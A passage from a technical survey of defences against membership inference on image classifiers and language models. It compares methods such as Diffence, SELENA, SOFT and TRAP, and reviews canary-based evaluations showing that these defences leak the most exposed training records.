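| MemGuard | 0 | 68.2% → 64.5% | 0.695 → 0.668 |
| SELENA | −2.1 | 60.9% → 55.2% | 0.622 → 0.560 |
| DP-SGD | −9.1 | 56.2% → 55.4% | 0.566 → 0.555 |

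Diffence keeps every predicted label, so the changes in model accuracy come entirely from the other defences. The paper reports that Diffence cut attack accuracy on the undefended model by a relative 15.8% (12 percentage points) and AUC by a relative 14.0% (11 points). The relative cuts in attack accuracy were 14.4% for HAMP, 12.2% for RelaxLoss and 9.3% for SELENA.

Most of the protection comes from the reconstruction and little from the selection rule. With random selection, the attack on the undefended model was 67.0% accurate, compared with 65.4% under the best-informed defender's rule. The rule for a defender who has only known members made the DP-SGD model slightly easier to attack, raising the AUC from 0.566 to 0.584.

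RelaxLoss and HAMP did badly here partly because Peng and colleagues tuned them to match the undefended model's accuracy. Peng and colleagues also ran a test on CIFAR-100 using the settings from each defence's own paper. In that test, adding Diffence lowered attack accuracy from 65.9% to 61.5% for HAMP and from 55.1% to 52.7% for SELENA, but left it almost unchanged for RelaxLoss (57.6% before and 57.7% after). The best attack on that RelaxLoss model was the correct-label rule, which Diffence can't weaken.

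More elaborate label-only attacks also work about as well as before, because Diffence returns the label that the classifier gives each altered copy of a photograph an attacker submits. An attack that measures how much a photograph must be altered to change its label was 69.5% accurate against an undefended model and 69.3% accurate with Diffence. Peng and colleagues left such attacks out of their main comparison as generally weaker, but a defence that weakens only other attacks can leave label-only attacks as the strongest. The researchers suggest combining Diffence with SELENA or HAMP to cover this weakness. SELENA lowered the same attack's accuracy to 58.9%, but HAMP's training step lowered it only to 66.8%.

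The evidence at low false-positive rates comes only from SVHN, because LiRA needed over 100 reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Diffence reduced the strongest attack's true-positive rate by an average of 53% across six models with other defences. On the otherwise undefended model, it reduced the rate by 64%, so the attack still identified about a third as many training members as before.

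The attackers in these tests knew about the defence and could run their own images through the same diffusion model. A stronger attacker could also repeat a query and average the answers for many different reconstructions. A model's predictions tend to be more stable around members, so a high average would still suggest membership. Storing the first answer, as with DynaNoise, would only partly prevent this.

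Diffence returns probabilities that are still meaningful, unlike HAMP or Neighborhood Blending. Calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.139 without a defence and between 0.126 and 0.142 with Diffence, while HAMP's training step more than tripled it.

Each query took about 82 milliseconds instead of 25, while MemGuard took around 640. These times are for 32 by 32 pixel images on one graphics processor, and larger images would take longer. The defender also needs a diffusion model. In the main tests, this model was trained on the classifier's own training images. A public model trained on ImageNet also worked, reducing attack accuracy by an average of 5.3% on the same three datasets, and by 6.0% and 9.9% on two sets of face photographs.

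Like any query defence, Diffence offers no protection against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier. If the diffusion model was trained on private images, it also needs protection because it can leak membership too.

### FISGuard: limiting what a shared update reveals

*FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) also acts on a model's inputs, but it does so during federated training and against a different attacker, the central server. It defends against ProjRes, an attack in which the server inspects a client's update without needing the model's outputs.

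ProjRes relies on the form of the gradient in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. For a batch of inputs xᵢ with error signals δᵢ, the gradient is

Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the inputs. If a batch produces 16 inputs of 768 numbers each, the rows span a subspace of at most 16 dimensions out of 768. A member's input lies in that subspace, while a non-member's almost always lies partly outside it. The attacker measures the part outside and guesses "member" if it is close to zero.

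FISGuard compresses each input with a fixed matrix Q, which the server calculates from public data before training. Clients train only the matrix that comes after Q, so their gradients contain the compressed inputs Qxᵢ. If Q reduces each input to eight numbers, a batch of 16 can cover all eight directions. Every compressed candidate then lies within the covered space, so the attacker's measurement is zero for both members and non-members.

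Jiang and Shen prove that ProjRes fails whenever the update covers the whole compressed space, but they state that the proof applies only to this attack. In tests of FISGuard on two language models and three text datasets, the attack's AUC was close to 0.5 in most cases, and accuracy stayed near that of the undefended model. FISGuard doesn't stop the finished model from fitting its training records too closely, so LiRA or a loss threshold might still work.

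### SELENA: labels from models that did not train on the record

SELENA, a defence from 2022, changes the labels that the released model learns from. Peng and colleagues used it with its original settings.

1. The developer trains 25 teacher models on overlapping parts of the data, arranged so that each record is missing from the training sets of exactly 10 teachers.
2. For each training record, the developer combines the confidence vectors of the 10 teachers that did not train on it.
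3. A student model trains on all the records, with these vectors as its labels. The developer releases only the student.

The student therefore learns to treat each member roughly as a model that had not trained on it would. Suppose the training data contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A model trained in the ordinary way eventually answers "dog", which is strong evidence of membership. The 10 teachers that did not train on the photograph will probably answer "cat", so the student learns "cat".

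Purifying training data reduces the gap between accuracy on training images and on new images, which purifying queries can't do. The correct-label rule relies on this gap. On CIFAR-100, SELENA lowered accuracy on training images from 100% to 77.3% and on new images from 78.4% to 75.0%. The strongest attack's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 55.1%. The correct-label rule would have been 60.8% accurate against the undefended model, but would be only 51.2% accurate against the student model that SELENA trains.

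SELENA has no formal guarantee, because a record can still affect the student indirectly. The mislabelled cat is in the training sets of the other 15 teachers, and those teachers help to label other photographs. If one of those photographs is nearly identical to the cat's, the wrong label can reach the student. The next section covers experiments that test how much this matters for the most vulnerable records.

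SELENA's main drawback is its training time. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it took 10.9 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.6 hours for an undefended model and 0.5 for RelaxLoss. Queries take no longer than usual because they go only to the single student model. SELENA probably loses accuracy partly because each teacher is trained on only 60% of the data.

Jiang and Shen describe a related method, MIAShield, which keeps several models and excludes those trained on the submitted record. This avoids needing a student model, but the service has to recognise its training records whenever someone submits one.

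### Data-free distillation: a student that trains on synthetic images

Data-free distillation trains the student without any of the private records. The developer trains a teacher on the private images in the ordinary way, then trains a generator to produce images that the teacher classifies confidently. The generator learns from the teacher's outputs, not directly from the private images. The teacher labels the synthetic images, the student learns to reproduce those labels, and the developer releases only the student.

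The student does not train directly on private images, so it has less opportunity to memorise them. But everything it learns comes from an unprotected teacher. If the teacher has memorised an unusual photograph, it may give unusual labels to synthetic images that resemble the photograph, and the student learns from those labels. The method was designed for cases where the original data is unavailable, and it sets no limit on this kind of leak.

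DMIG, another method that Jiang and Shen describe, trains its generator directly on the sensitive data and then trains the classifier on the generator's output. The synthetic records may be more realistic, but the generator can memorise and reproduce real records. In both methods, the quality of the synthetic data limits how good the classifier can be. Both also take more computation because they train two or three models instead of one.

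### SOFT: paraphrasing text before the model memorises it

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the extra leakage from fine-tuning a language model to smaller datasets and repeated passes through them. In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reduce this leakage by paraphrasing the training texts that the model already predicts well.

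1. The model trains once on all the original texts.
2. Before each later pass, the developer measures the model's loss on every training text and on a separate validation set.
3. Any training text with a loss below the average validation loss counts as vulnerable. Another language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, paraphrases part of it. By default, SOFT keeps the first half and paraphrases the second.
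4. The model trains on the paraphrased texts together with the untouched ones, and the process repeats from step 2.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for three passes on 1,000 texts from each of six sources, including scientific papers, Wikipedia and computer code. They used ten attacks, most of which relied on the model's loss or a variant of it, such as Min-K%. The "ratio" attack divided the model's loss by that of a reference model, and an ensemble combined several of these signals. The table also includes LoRA, the usual kind of adapter.

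| Average over six sources | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten attacks, AUC | 0.819 | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| All ten attacks, TPR at 1% FPR | 36.0% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Ratio attack, AUC | 0.948 | 0.783 | 0.546 |
| Ratio attack, TPR at 1% FPR | 83.8% | 25.2% | 4.7% |

The averages over all ten attacks understate the danger, because one of the ten uses only the words in the text, not the model, to check that members and non-members come from similar sources. The ratio attack is more informative. SOFT greatly reduced that attack's true-positive rate, but on general web text the attack still identified 9.3% of members, about nine times as many as guessing would.

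Fine-tuning with SOFT improves the model less than full fine-tuning does. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. On scientific papers, perplexity was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after full fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT, so SOFT kept about 70% of the improvement. When another language model graded answers to questions about the training texts, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.68 and the SOFT model 0.66.

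### SOFT against differential privacy

Zhang and colleagues compared SOFT with DP-LoRA, which applies DP-SGD to an adapter, using a smaller Llama model and the scientific papers.

| Method | Perplexity | Loss attack, AUC | Ratio attack, AUC | Ensemble attack, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.19 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.544 |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 1 | 12.86 | 0.515 | 0.497 | 0.566 |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 10 | 12.65 | 0.543 | 0.492 | 0.554 |
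| DP-LoRA, ε = 100 | 11.66 | 0.656 | 0.552 | 0.735 |
| SOFT | 11.58 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.573 |

SOFT had the best perplexity. Only DP-LoRA at ε = 100 came close, but it leaked much more. SOFT added 16% to the computation, compared with 67% for DP-LoRA at ε = 1. The comparison favours SOFT, though, because a thousand texts is a very small dataset for differential privacy and part of DP-LoRA's loss of utility may come from the adapter. Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere that LoRA loses utility even without noise.

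The AUCs also understate SOFT's weakness against attackers who know about it. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who used SOFT's paraphrasing model to make several versions of each candidate text and then combined their scores. The AUC rose only from 0.568 to 0.595, and they conclude that the defence is unaffected. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 14.9% of members instead of 3.3%. The same kind of attack found 25.8% with no defence, so adapting to SOFT undid about half of its protection at that rate.

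The choice of paraphraser matters for the same reason. Sending private text to a commercial service is itself a privacy risk, so a developer might prefer a model that runs locally. Zhang and colleagues tried BART, a small open model, and describe its protection as comparable. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the plain loss attack found 13.7% of members with BART, compared with 13.1% with no defence and 0.6% with the commercial paraphrasers.

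The selection rule can also miss vulnerable texts because it compares every text's loss with the same threshold. Suppose the threshold, the average validation loss, is 2.5. An unusual text would have a loss of 5.0 if the model had not trained on it, and three passes of training lower that to 2.7. SOFT never paraphrases this text because its loss stays above the threshold, but an attacker with a good reference model would notice the drop of 2.3. Zhang and colleagues' ratio attack used OpenLLaMA-7B as its reference, and the original Llama model, or one fine-tuned on similar text, might have revealed more. The first pass over the original texts also leaves a trace that later paraphrasing may not remove.

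Attacks on fine-tuned models have also improved since then. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models on texts they choose, so they know which texts are members, and train a classifier to recognise members from per-token statistics. The classifier had an AUC of 0.908 on models of the same general type that it had not trained on. An attacker could use SOFT to fine-tune the models used to train the classifier, which could then learn any trace the defence leaves.

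Paraphrasing also preserves the facts in a text. A reworded medical note still links a patient to a diagnosis, and a phone number cannot be paraphrased. SOFT makes it harder to show that an exact text was in the training data, but it does not hide what the text was about.

### Treating memorised tokens separately

Two other defences work on single tokens and leave the text unchanged. Both compare the model being trained with a reference model trained on different data from the same source. The example below shows the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each of three tokens from an invented message.

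| Token | Reference model | Model in training | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 60% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Difficult technical term | 5% | 3% | −0.51 |
| Digit of a phone number | 10% | 80% | 2.08 |

The common word is easy for both models, so a high probability says nothing about memorisation. The digit is predictable only to a model that trained on this message. Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, sort the tokens in each batch by this comparison. Their method, DuoLearn, lowers the loss on those with the lowest ratios, such as the technical term, and raises it on those with the highest, such as the digit:

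loss = (loss on hard tokens) − α × (loss on memorised tokens)

The weight α sets the strength of the unlearning. Tokens in between, such as the common word, play no part in that step.

Tran and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 3,000 texts. For Llama-2 with Wikipedia articles, ordinary fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 3.83, and a reference-based attack had an AUC of 0.936. DP-SGD raised the perplexity to 4.49 and lowered the AUC to 0.516, while DuoLearn raised the perplexity to 4.01 and lowered the AUC to 0.440. Goldfish, a simpler method that leaves out pseudorandomly chosen tokens, lowered the AUC only to 0.929.

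DuoLearn's AUC of 0.440 is not better protection than DP-SGD's 0.516, although the paper describes it as slightly better. The method overcorrected, so the attack tended to rank members as less likely than non-members to have been in the training data. An attacker who noticed this could reverse every guess and get an AUC of 0.560.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, try to avoid overcorrection by acting only when the model gives a token more probability than the reference does. They split the private data in half, train the reference on one half in the ordinary way, and train the model they will release on the other. For each token, the loss is

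−ln(p) + w × max(0, ln(p/p_ref) − c)

where p and p_ref are the two models' probabilities for the correct token, w is the strength of the penalty and c is a tolerance, usually zero. Below the tolerance, the token has its normal effect on training. Above it, the penalty multiplies that effect by 1 − w. With w at 1, training simply stops pushing up the digit's probability once it exceeds the reference's 10%. With w above 1, training pushes it back down.

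TRAP gives every token its own target, much as LiRA gives every record its own threshold. RelaxLoss sets one target for the average loss of a batch, which a few memorised digits hardly affect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 random four-digit numbers among 2,000 ordinary job-application records. The undefended model memorised the numbers almost perfectly while its overall loss looked normal. TRAP reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model, and loss on new records rose by only a few thousandths.

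They also tested models of up to eight billion parameters, using medical cases linked to patient identifiers and student essays containing personal details. RelaxLoss, flooding and the confidence penalty made little difference at any setting. DP training reduced memorisation to the untrained level only when it also removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. Adapters did well on the essays, where adding TRAP to an adapter gave the best result, but on the medical cases they lost as much performance as DP training.

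TRAP needs no list of sensitive words. The developer has to train a reference model first, and using it adds at most about a third to the computation of each later training step. The released model learns from only half the data, though in these tests it still balanced utility and memorisation better than rival methods that used all of it. The reference model has no protection, so the developer has to delete it or guard it as carefully as the records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains reference models with TRAP, and such an attacker could learn how much of a trace remains on each text.

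## Testing the defences on their most vulnerable records

Designers of a defence usually measure how many members an attack finds across a whole dataset, which can hide a serious risk to the few people whose records stand out. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five defences (RelaxLoss, HAMP, SELENA, data-free distillation and a method based on self-supervised learning) on records designed to be as exposed as possible. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the standard LiRA attack found 1.3% to 6.8% of members among ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while attacks adapted to each defence found 28.5% to 74.1% of members among the deliberately vulnerable images.

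### Three faults in earlier tests

Aerni and colleagues criticise earlier tests for averaging over a dataset, using weak attacks and comparing defences with poor versions of DP-SGD.

TPR at low FPR still averages over all members, although Carlini and colleagues proposed it because accuracy and AUC hide exposed individuals. It can therefore be low even when an attacker can identify one patient's record with certainty, and the attacker's failure to identify other records doesn't make that patient any safer.

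Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd defence they call "name and shame". The developer picks one person in advance and, instead of a model, publishes a 1 if that person's record is in the training data and a 0 if it isn't. The chosen person has no privacy, while everyone else has perfect privacy because the output doesn't depend on their records.

This defence passes the usual tests even though it leaves the chosen person fully exposed. Suppose the training data contains 25,000 records, including that person's. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can flag that person and guess at random about the rest, correctly identifying about 26 members. The true-positive rate is then 0.104%, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing. Doubling the dataset halves this difference, so the defence seems to improve although the chosen person is no better protected.

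The criticism of weak attacks applies both to old attacks and to strong ones that the tester hasn't adapted to the defence. LiRA is based on the assumption that the model's confidence is the strongest sign of membership. If a defence scrambles the confidence vector, or if most memorisation happens in a training stage that doesn't use the labels, LiRA can fail while a different attack succeeds.

Designers usually justify a heuristic defence by saying it is more accurate than DP-SGD. Yet none of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They mostly used the 2016 algorithm without later improvements, and set ε at around 8 or less. Aerni and colleagues consider this an unfair standard for DP-SGD, since the heuristic defences guarantee no ε at all.

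### How exposed the worst record is

To measure how much an average can understate the risk to the most vulnerable records, they used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They took 64 as LiRA's reference models and attacked the other 19,936.

They first evaluated the attack in the usual way, with one threshold per model, set so that the attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of that model's non-members. On average, it found about 4% of members. They then set a separate threshold for each image, so that the attack wrongly flagged that image in 0.1% of the models not trained on it. The attack correctly flagged the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

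The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, including people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. Such images are rare, and exposure falls quickly further down the ranking. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most exposed images, the true-positive rate was 63%, so even a test on the most exposed 1% of records understates the risk to those at the very top. The comparison of RelaxLoss and PAST on the 500 easiest members to identify has the same weakness.

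### A test with 500 canaries and 64 models

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence. But measuring an error rate of 0.1% takes only several thousand guesses about non-members, and the guesses can come from many records as well as many models. Aerni and colleagues therefore use a set of canaries designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real record.

1. They set aside 500 CIFAR-10 training images and turn them into canaries, or replace them with canaries.
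2. They train 64 models with the defence. Every model trains on the other 49,500 images, and each canary goes into a random half of the models.
3. They attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as reference models. The attacker's reference models therefore have the same defence as the target.
4. They pool the 32,000 guesses and report the true-positive rate on the canaries alone. Half of the guesses concern non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false accusations.

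Training on one canary should not help the model learn the others. A single image of a boat on land is unusual, but from 500 of them the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each image would then be less exposed. Random wrong labels avoid this because there is no pattern to learn. On undefended models, 500 mislabelled images gave almost the same results as the most exposed real image.

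Mislabelled images aren't suitable canaries for every defence, so Aerni and colleagues chose canaries separately for each one. They also tuned any privacy settings a defence had for the most protection that kept accuracy on new images at 88% or more. RelaxLoss's original CIFAR-10 models were only about 74% accurate.

### What the defences leaked

| Defence | Accuracy on new images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries, adapted attack | Canaries |
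|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% | Mislabelled images |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% | Mislabelled images |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% | Mislabelled images with a duplicate |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% | Mislabelled images |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% | ImageNet pictures |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% | ImageNet pictures |

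An undefended model leaked 13.4% of ordinary members and 100% of canaries. RelaxLoss cut the average leak to about a sixth of its undefended level but left three-quarters of the canaries exposed, and standard LiRA could find them. This supports the earlier argument that controlling the average loss of a batch does little to protect a mislabelled photograph. The target loss was 0.59, and each batch held so few canaries that the model could memorise them without moving the average much.

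Data-free distillation leaked the least on ordinary images but the second most on canaries. Some researchers had argued that the method is private because its synthetic images don't look like the originals. The result shows that a student model can learn a wrong label that its teacher memorised, even though the student never sees the image. Aerni and colleagues don't trace how this happens.

HAMP needed a different attack because it returns confidence values taken from a random input. For each image, the attacker submits 18 versions, made by flipping it and shifting it up to four pixels, and records which the model labels correctly. A simple classifier, trained on the reference models' answers, turns these 18 results into a probability of membership. On ordinary images this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA, and on canaries it found 28.5% of members.

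HAMP's figure is the lowest of the five defences, but it probably understates the leak because HAMP's attacker had the least information to work with. When Aerni and colleagues removed the output stage and ran LiRA on the model itself, they identified more than twice as many canaries. They suspect that a label-only attack with more queries could close the gap.

Self-supervised learning first trains an encoder without labels. The encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and it learns to produce similar numbers for altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier then learns to predict labels from those numbers. Aerni and colleagues included this method to show how an unsuitable attack can give misleading results, although it was not designed as a defence against membership inference.

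LiRA works poorly here because the labels affect only the final classifier. An adapted attack makes two altered copies of an image and measures how similar the encoder's outputs are, which tend to be more alike for members. With the MoCo version of the method, the adapted attack raised the true-positive rate on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%.

Mislabelled canaries don't work against an encoder trained without labels, and the final classifier gave the wrong label to only 1.3% of them. ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, were much more exposed because they looked unlike the rest of the training data. The attacker in these tests had direct access to the encoder, so the self-supervised learning results are not directly comparable with the others, which assume an attacker who can only query the finished model.

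### Why near-duplicates defeat SELENA

SELENA labels each training record using the 10 of its 25 teachers that did not train on it. Those 10 provably reveal nothing about whether the record is a member if the student queries them only on that record. But the student also learns from the teachers' outputs for every other record.

Suppose photograph A, the cat mislabelled "dog" in the earlier example, has a correctly labelled near-duplicate, photograph B. Of the 10 teachers that label B, six on average will have trained on A and learned to label similar pictures "dog". The student therefore learns to classify B as probably a dog.

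If A had not been in the training data, all the teachers would probably have answered "cat" for B. An attacker who submits A and sees the model lean towards "dog" therefore has strong evidence that A is a member.

Aerni and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. The attack had a true-positive rate of 13.8% on mislabelled canaries on their own, about twice its rate on ordinary images. The researchers then made 250 pairs of identical images, mislabelled one image in each pair, and tested only the mislabelled ones. The rate rose to 52.7%. It could hardly have gone much higher, because the leak depends on the correctly labelled twin being in the training data, and the twin was there only half the time.

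In a harsher test, the researchers gave both copies the same wrong label and put one of them in every model's training data. The attack then found 99.7% of the canaries. This set-up is less realistic, since they found no such pair in CIFAR-10. It resembles an attack in which someone plants copies of a target's record.

They also queried the teachers directly, without planting any duplicates. Querying them with a mislabelled image revealed nothing about that image, as the proof implies, but querying them with the most similar other image in the training data revealed nearly as much as attacking the finished student.

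SELENA's designers argued that mislabelled near-duplicates are unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". A medical dataset with several scans of each patient could contain many more. Near-duplicates can cause the leak in SELENA, even though they made undefended models harder to attack in the RMIA and LiRA experiments described earlier.

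### DP-SGD with almost no noise

Aerni and colleagues then tested how DP-SGD would perform if its developer cared only about accuracy and resistance to known attacks. They added recent improvements, such as averaging the gradients of eight altered copies of each image, and reduced the noise until the models were about as accurate as those with heuristic defences. They tried three kinds of canary on each model (mislabelled images, ImageNet pictures and blank images of a single colour) and reported the worst result for privacy.

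| Model | Noise multiplier σ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy on new images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.2 | about 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 0.00625 | about 1.8 × 10⁸ | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 0.003125 | about 1.1 × 10⁹ | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| Undefended | – | – | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

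The medium-accuracy model was as accurate as HAMP and leaked less than a tenth as much. Aerni and colleagues also report that every heuristic defence with accuracy similar to that of the 91% DP-SGD model leaked at least 5.5 times as much. SELENA leaked 5.5 times as much and data-free distillation leaked 7.6 times as much. Both were one or two points more accurate than the DP-SGD model.

DP-SGD's advantage disappears just above 91% accuracy. Raising its accuracy by less than a point increased the leak from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than that model and leaked less, but both would expose more than half of the canaries. Aerni and colleagues suggest that no defence may be able to protect the most vulnerable records at such high accuracy without public data, because classifying rare images correctly may require memorising similar ones.

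An ε of 10⁸ provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. At a noise multiplier of 0.00625, a record whose gradient is at the clipping limit shifts the sum by 160 standard deviations of the noise, so an attacker who saw one update and knew the other gradients could detect it with near certainty. The 91% model is therefore a heuristic defence like the others, which makes the comparison fair, but a future attack could break it too. Developers willing to give up the guarantee can use DP-SGD with very little noise, which required about as much training compute as the least demanding defences tested. The same software can provide a meaningful guarantee if the developer later increases the noise enough.

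Gradient clipping or shorter training could each account for much of the canaries' protection, so the comparison doesn't show that the noise is responsible. The 91% model clipped every gradient, which limits how much one mislabelled image can change the parameters, and it made only 16 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the undefended model.

DP-SGD may also have had an easier test than its rivals. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA because they knew of no better attack on the finished model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* found that, on CIFAR-10, an image made from the pattern that varies least in the data was a far more revealing canary than a mislabelled image. Aerni and colleagues did not try that kind of canary, so 9.5% is best read as a minimum, although the models in the other paper had far more noise.

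### Other datasets and tests with a single model

All of these results come from CIFAR-10. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, repeated the test for undefended models, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. CINIC-10 is larger than CIFAR-10 but has the same ten classes, and they removed the CIFAR-10 images from it. They again used 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models.

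Their main aim was to replace the 64 models with one, since nobody can retrain a large commercial model dozens of times for a privacy test. Existing one-round tests compare every canary's loss with the same threshold. Rita and colleagues instead estimate what to expect for each canary by querying the target model on similar images.

1. They use Stable Diffusion to generate variations of the canary.
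2. They score the variations with the target model, using LiRA's scale, and fit a normal curve to the scores.
3. They check how far the canary's own score lies above that curve.

The variations stand in for reference models that did not train on the canary. They have to be fairly similar to the canary, but if they are too similar, a model that memorised it will score them like members too. An auditor inside the company can reduce this problem by scoring the variations on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it memorised much, but an outside attacker usually can't. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

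| Defence and data | One round, single threshold | One round, variations and early copy | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| None, CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| None, CINIC-10 | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| RelaxLoss, CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| RelaxLoss, CINIC-10 | 11.0% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| DP-SGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
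| DP-SGD, CIFAR-100 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| DP-SGD, CINIC-10 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 4.4% |

The LiRA column suggests that Aerni and colleagues' findings on RelaxLoss and DP-SGD hold beyond CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, RelaxLoss left most canaries exposed, while DP-SGD protected most of them. However, all three contain small photographs, and nobody has shown the same for medical records or text. The test did not include HAMP, SELENA or data-free distillation.

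The one-round tests are better at finding a leak than at ruling one out. On CIFAR-10, a developer who used the single threshold would conclude that RelaxLoss exposes 1% of canaries, but LiRA finds 69%. The new method finds 21.5%, which is enough to reject the defence but still greatly understates the leak. Rita and colleagues tried 36 settings for the image generator and reported the best, so an auditor who chose the settings in advance might do somewhat worse.

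### What a canary result measures

A canary's true-positive rate estimates the risk to the most exposed person in a dataset, not the number of people at risk. Jebreel and colleagues, who doubt that the threat is real, argue that relying on membership inference to measure privacy leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for stronger defences than they need. A developer would make this kind of mistake by reading RelaxLoss's 74.1% as the share of patients an attacker could name. But the image detected 99.9% of the time was a real one from a standard dataset, so the worst case doesn't occur only with artificial canaries.

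Mislabelled canaries can also change the model they are meant to test. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) mislabelled between 1% and 50% of CIFAR-100's training images and found that models became more vulnerable as the share rose. This is probably a small problem for Aerni and colleagues' results, because canaries made up only about 0.5% to 1% of the training images in any one model and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point at most.

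*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two statistical problems that affect most tests of this kind. One comes from drawing every model's training data from the same fixed collection. The models then resemble one another more than models trained on independent samples would, which makes the effect of a single record easier to see.

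If each model trains on half of the collection, the variance from the choice of data is half what it should be. If all the variance came from this source, a record's "with" and "without" curves that should be 2 standard deviations apart would appear to be 2.8 apart, and the true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR would rise from about 14% to about 40%. The real error is smaller because training itself also adds randomness.

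Aerni and colleagues keep 99% of the training images the same in every model. This doesn't seem to make the bias much worse, since they found almost no difference when they varied these images instead. But both versions drew on the same 50,000 images, so the comparison can't rule out all of the bias.

The other problem comes from pooling the scores of different records under one threshold. Suppose an attacker flags every record with a likelihood ratio above 20. The attacker will wrongly flag a non-member 0.30% of the time if training on it would shift its score by 4 standard deviations, but only 0.02% of the time if the shift would be 1 standard deviation. An overall false-positive rate of 0.1% can therefore hide a higher rate for some of the most exposed records, and Jälkö and colleagues warn that this can distort comparisons of how private two defences are. The distortion should be smaller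 for a set of similar canaries than for a whole dataset, and it doesn't affect the 99.9% figure, which had its own threshold.

### Later tests, and defences nobody has tested this way

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reimplemented HAMP and the label-only attack and got the same true-positive rate of 28.5%. It then ran the attack against its own filter for records with large gradients, this time used without DP-SGD's clipping and noise. The attack found only 0.95% of the canaries.

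That result is less impressive than it looks. Aerni and colleagues designed the label-only attack for a defence that hides the model's confidence, but the filter leaves the confidence visible, so LiRA would have been the natural test. Mislabelled images also tend to have large gradients, which makes them the easiest canaries for the filter to discard.

The same researchers tried to build an image that would escape the filter when used with DP-SGD. They altered a mislabelled digit step by step, penalising large gradients, so that the model would fit its wrong label more easily and its gradient would stay below the cut-off. The filter still discarded the digit, after an average of 17 of 100 passes in the best case, compared with about 6 without the penalty. The altered digit was also harder to detect in an unfiltered model, with a measured ε of 1.96 instead of 2.45. Aerni and colleagues call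 for this kind of adaptive test, but someone else might still succeed where the defence's own designers failed.

Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, responded to the critique by concentrating protection on the most exposed records. They train reference models and score each record by

t = (mean score with − mean score without) / √(variance with + variance without)

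The hard record in the earlier LiRA example would score 2.8 and the easy one 0.35. Records with a high t then get less weight in training, and the algorithm adds noise to the gradients. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the risk at least tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. The method has no formal guarantee because it doesn't clip gradients. The scores also describe an undefended model, and Brännvall and colleagues cite evidence that removing the most exposed records can expose previously safe ones.

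The HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA teams do not appear to have published a reply to Aerni and colleagues, and no one appears to have tested Purifier or Diffence on canaries. Aerni and colleagues left out MemGuard and prediction purification because earlier attacks had defeated both.

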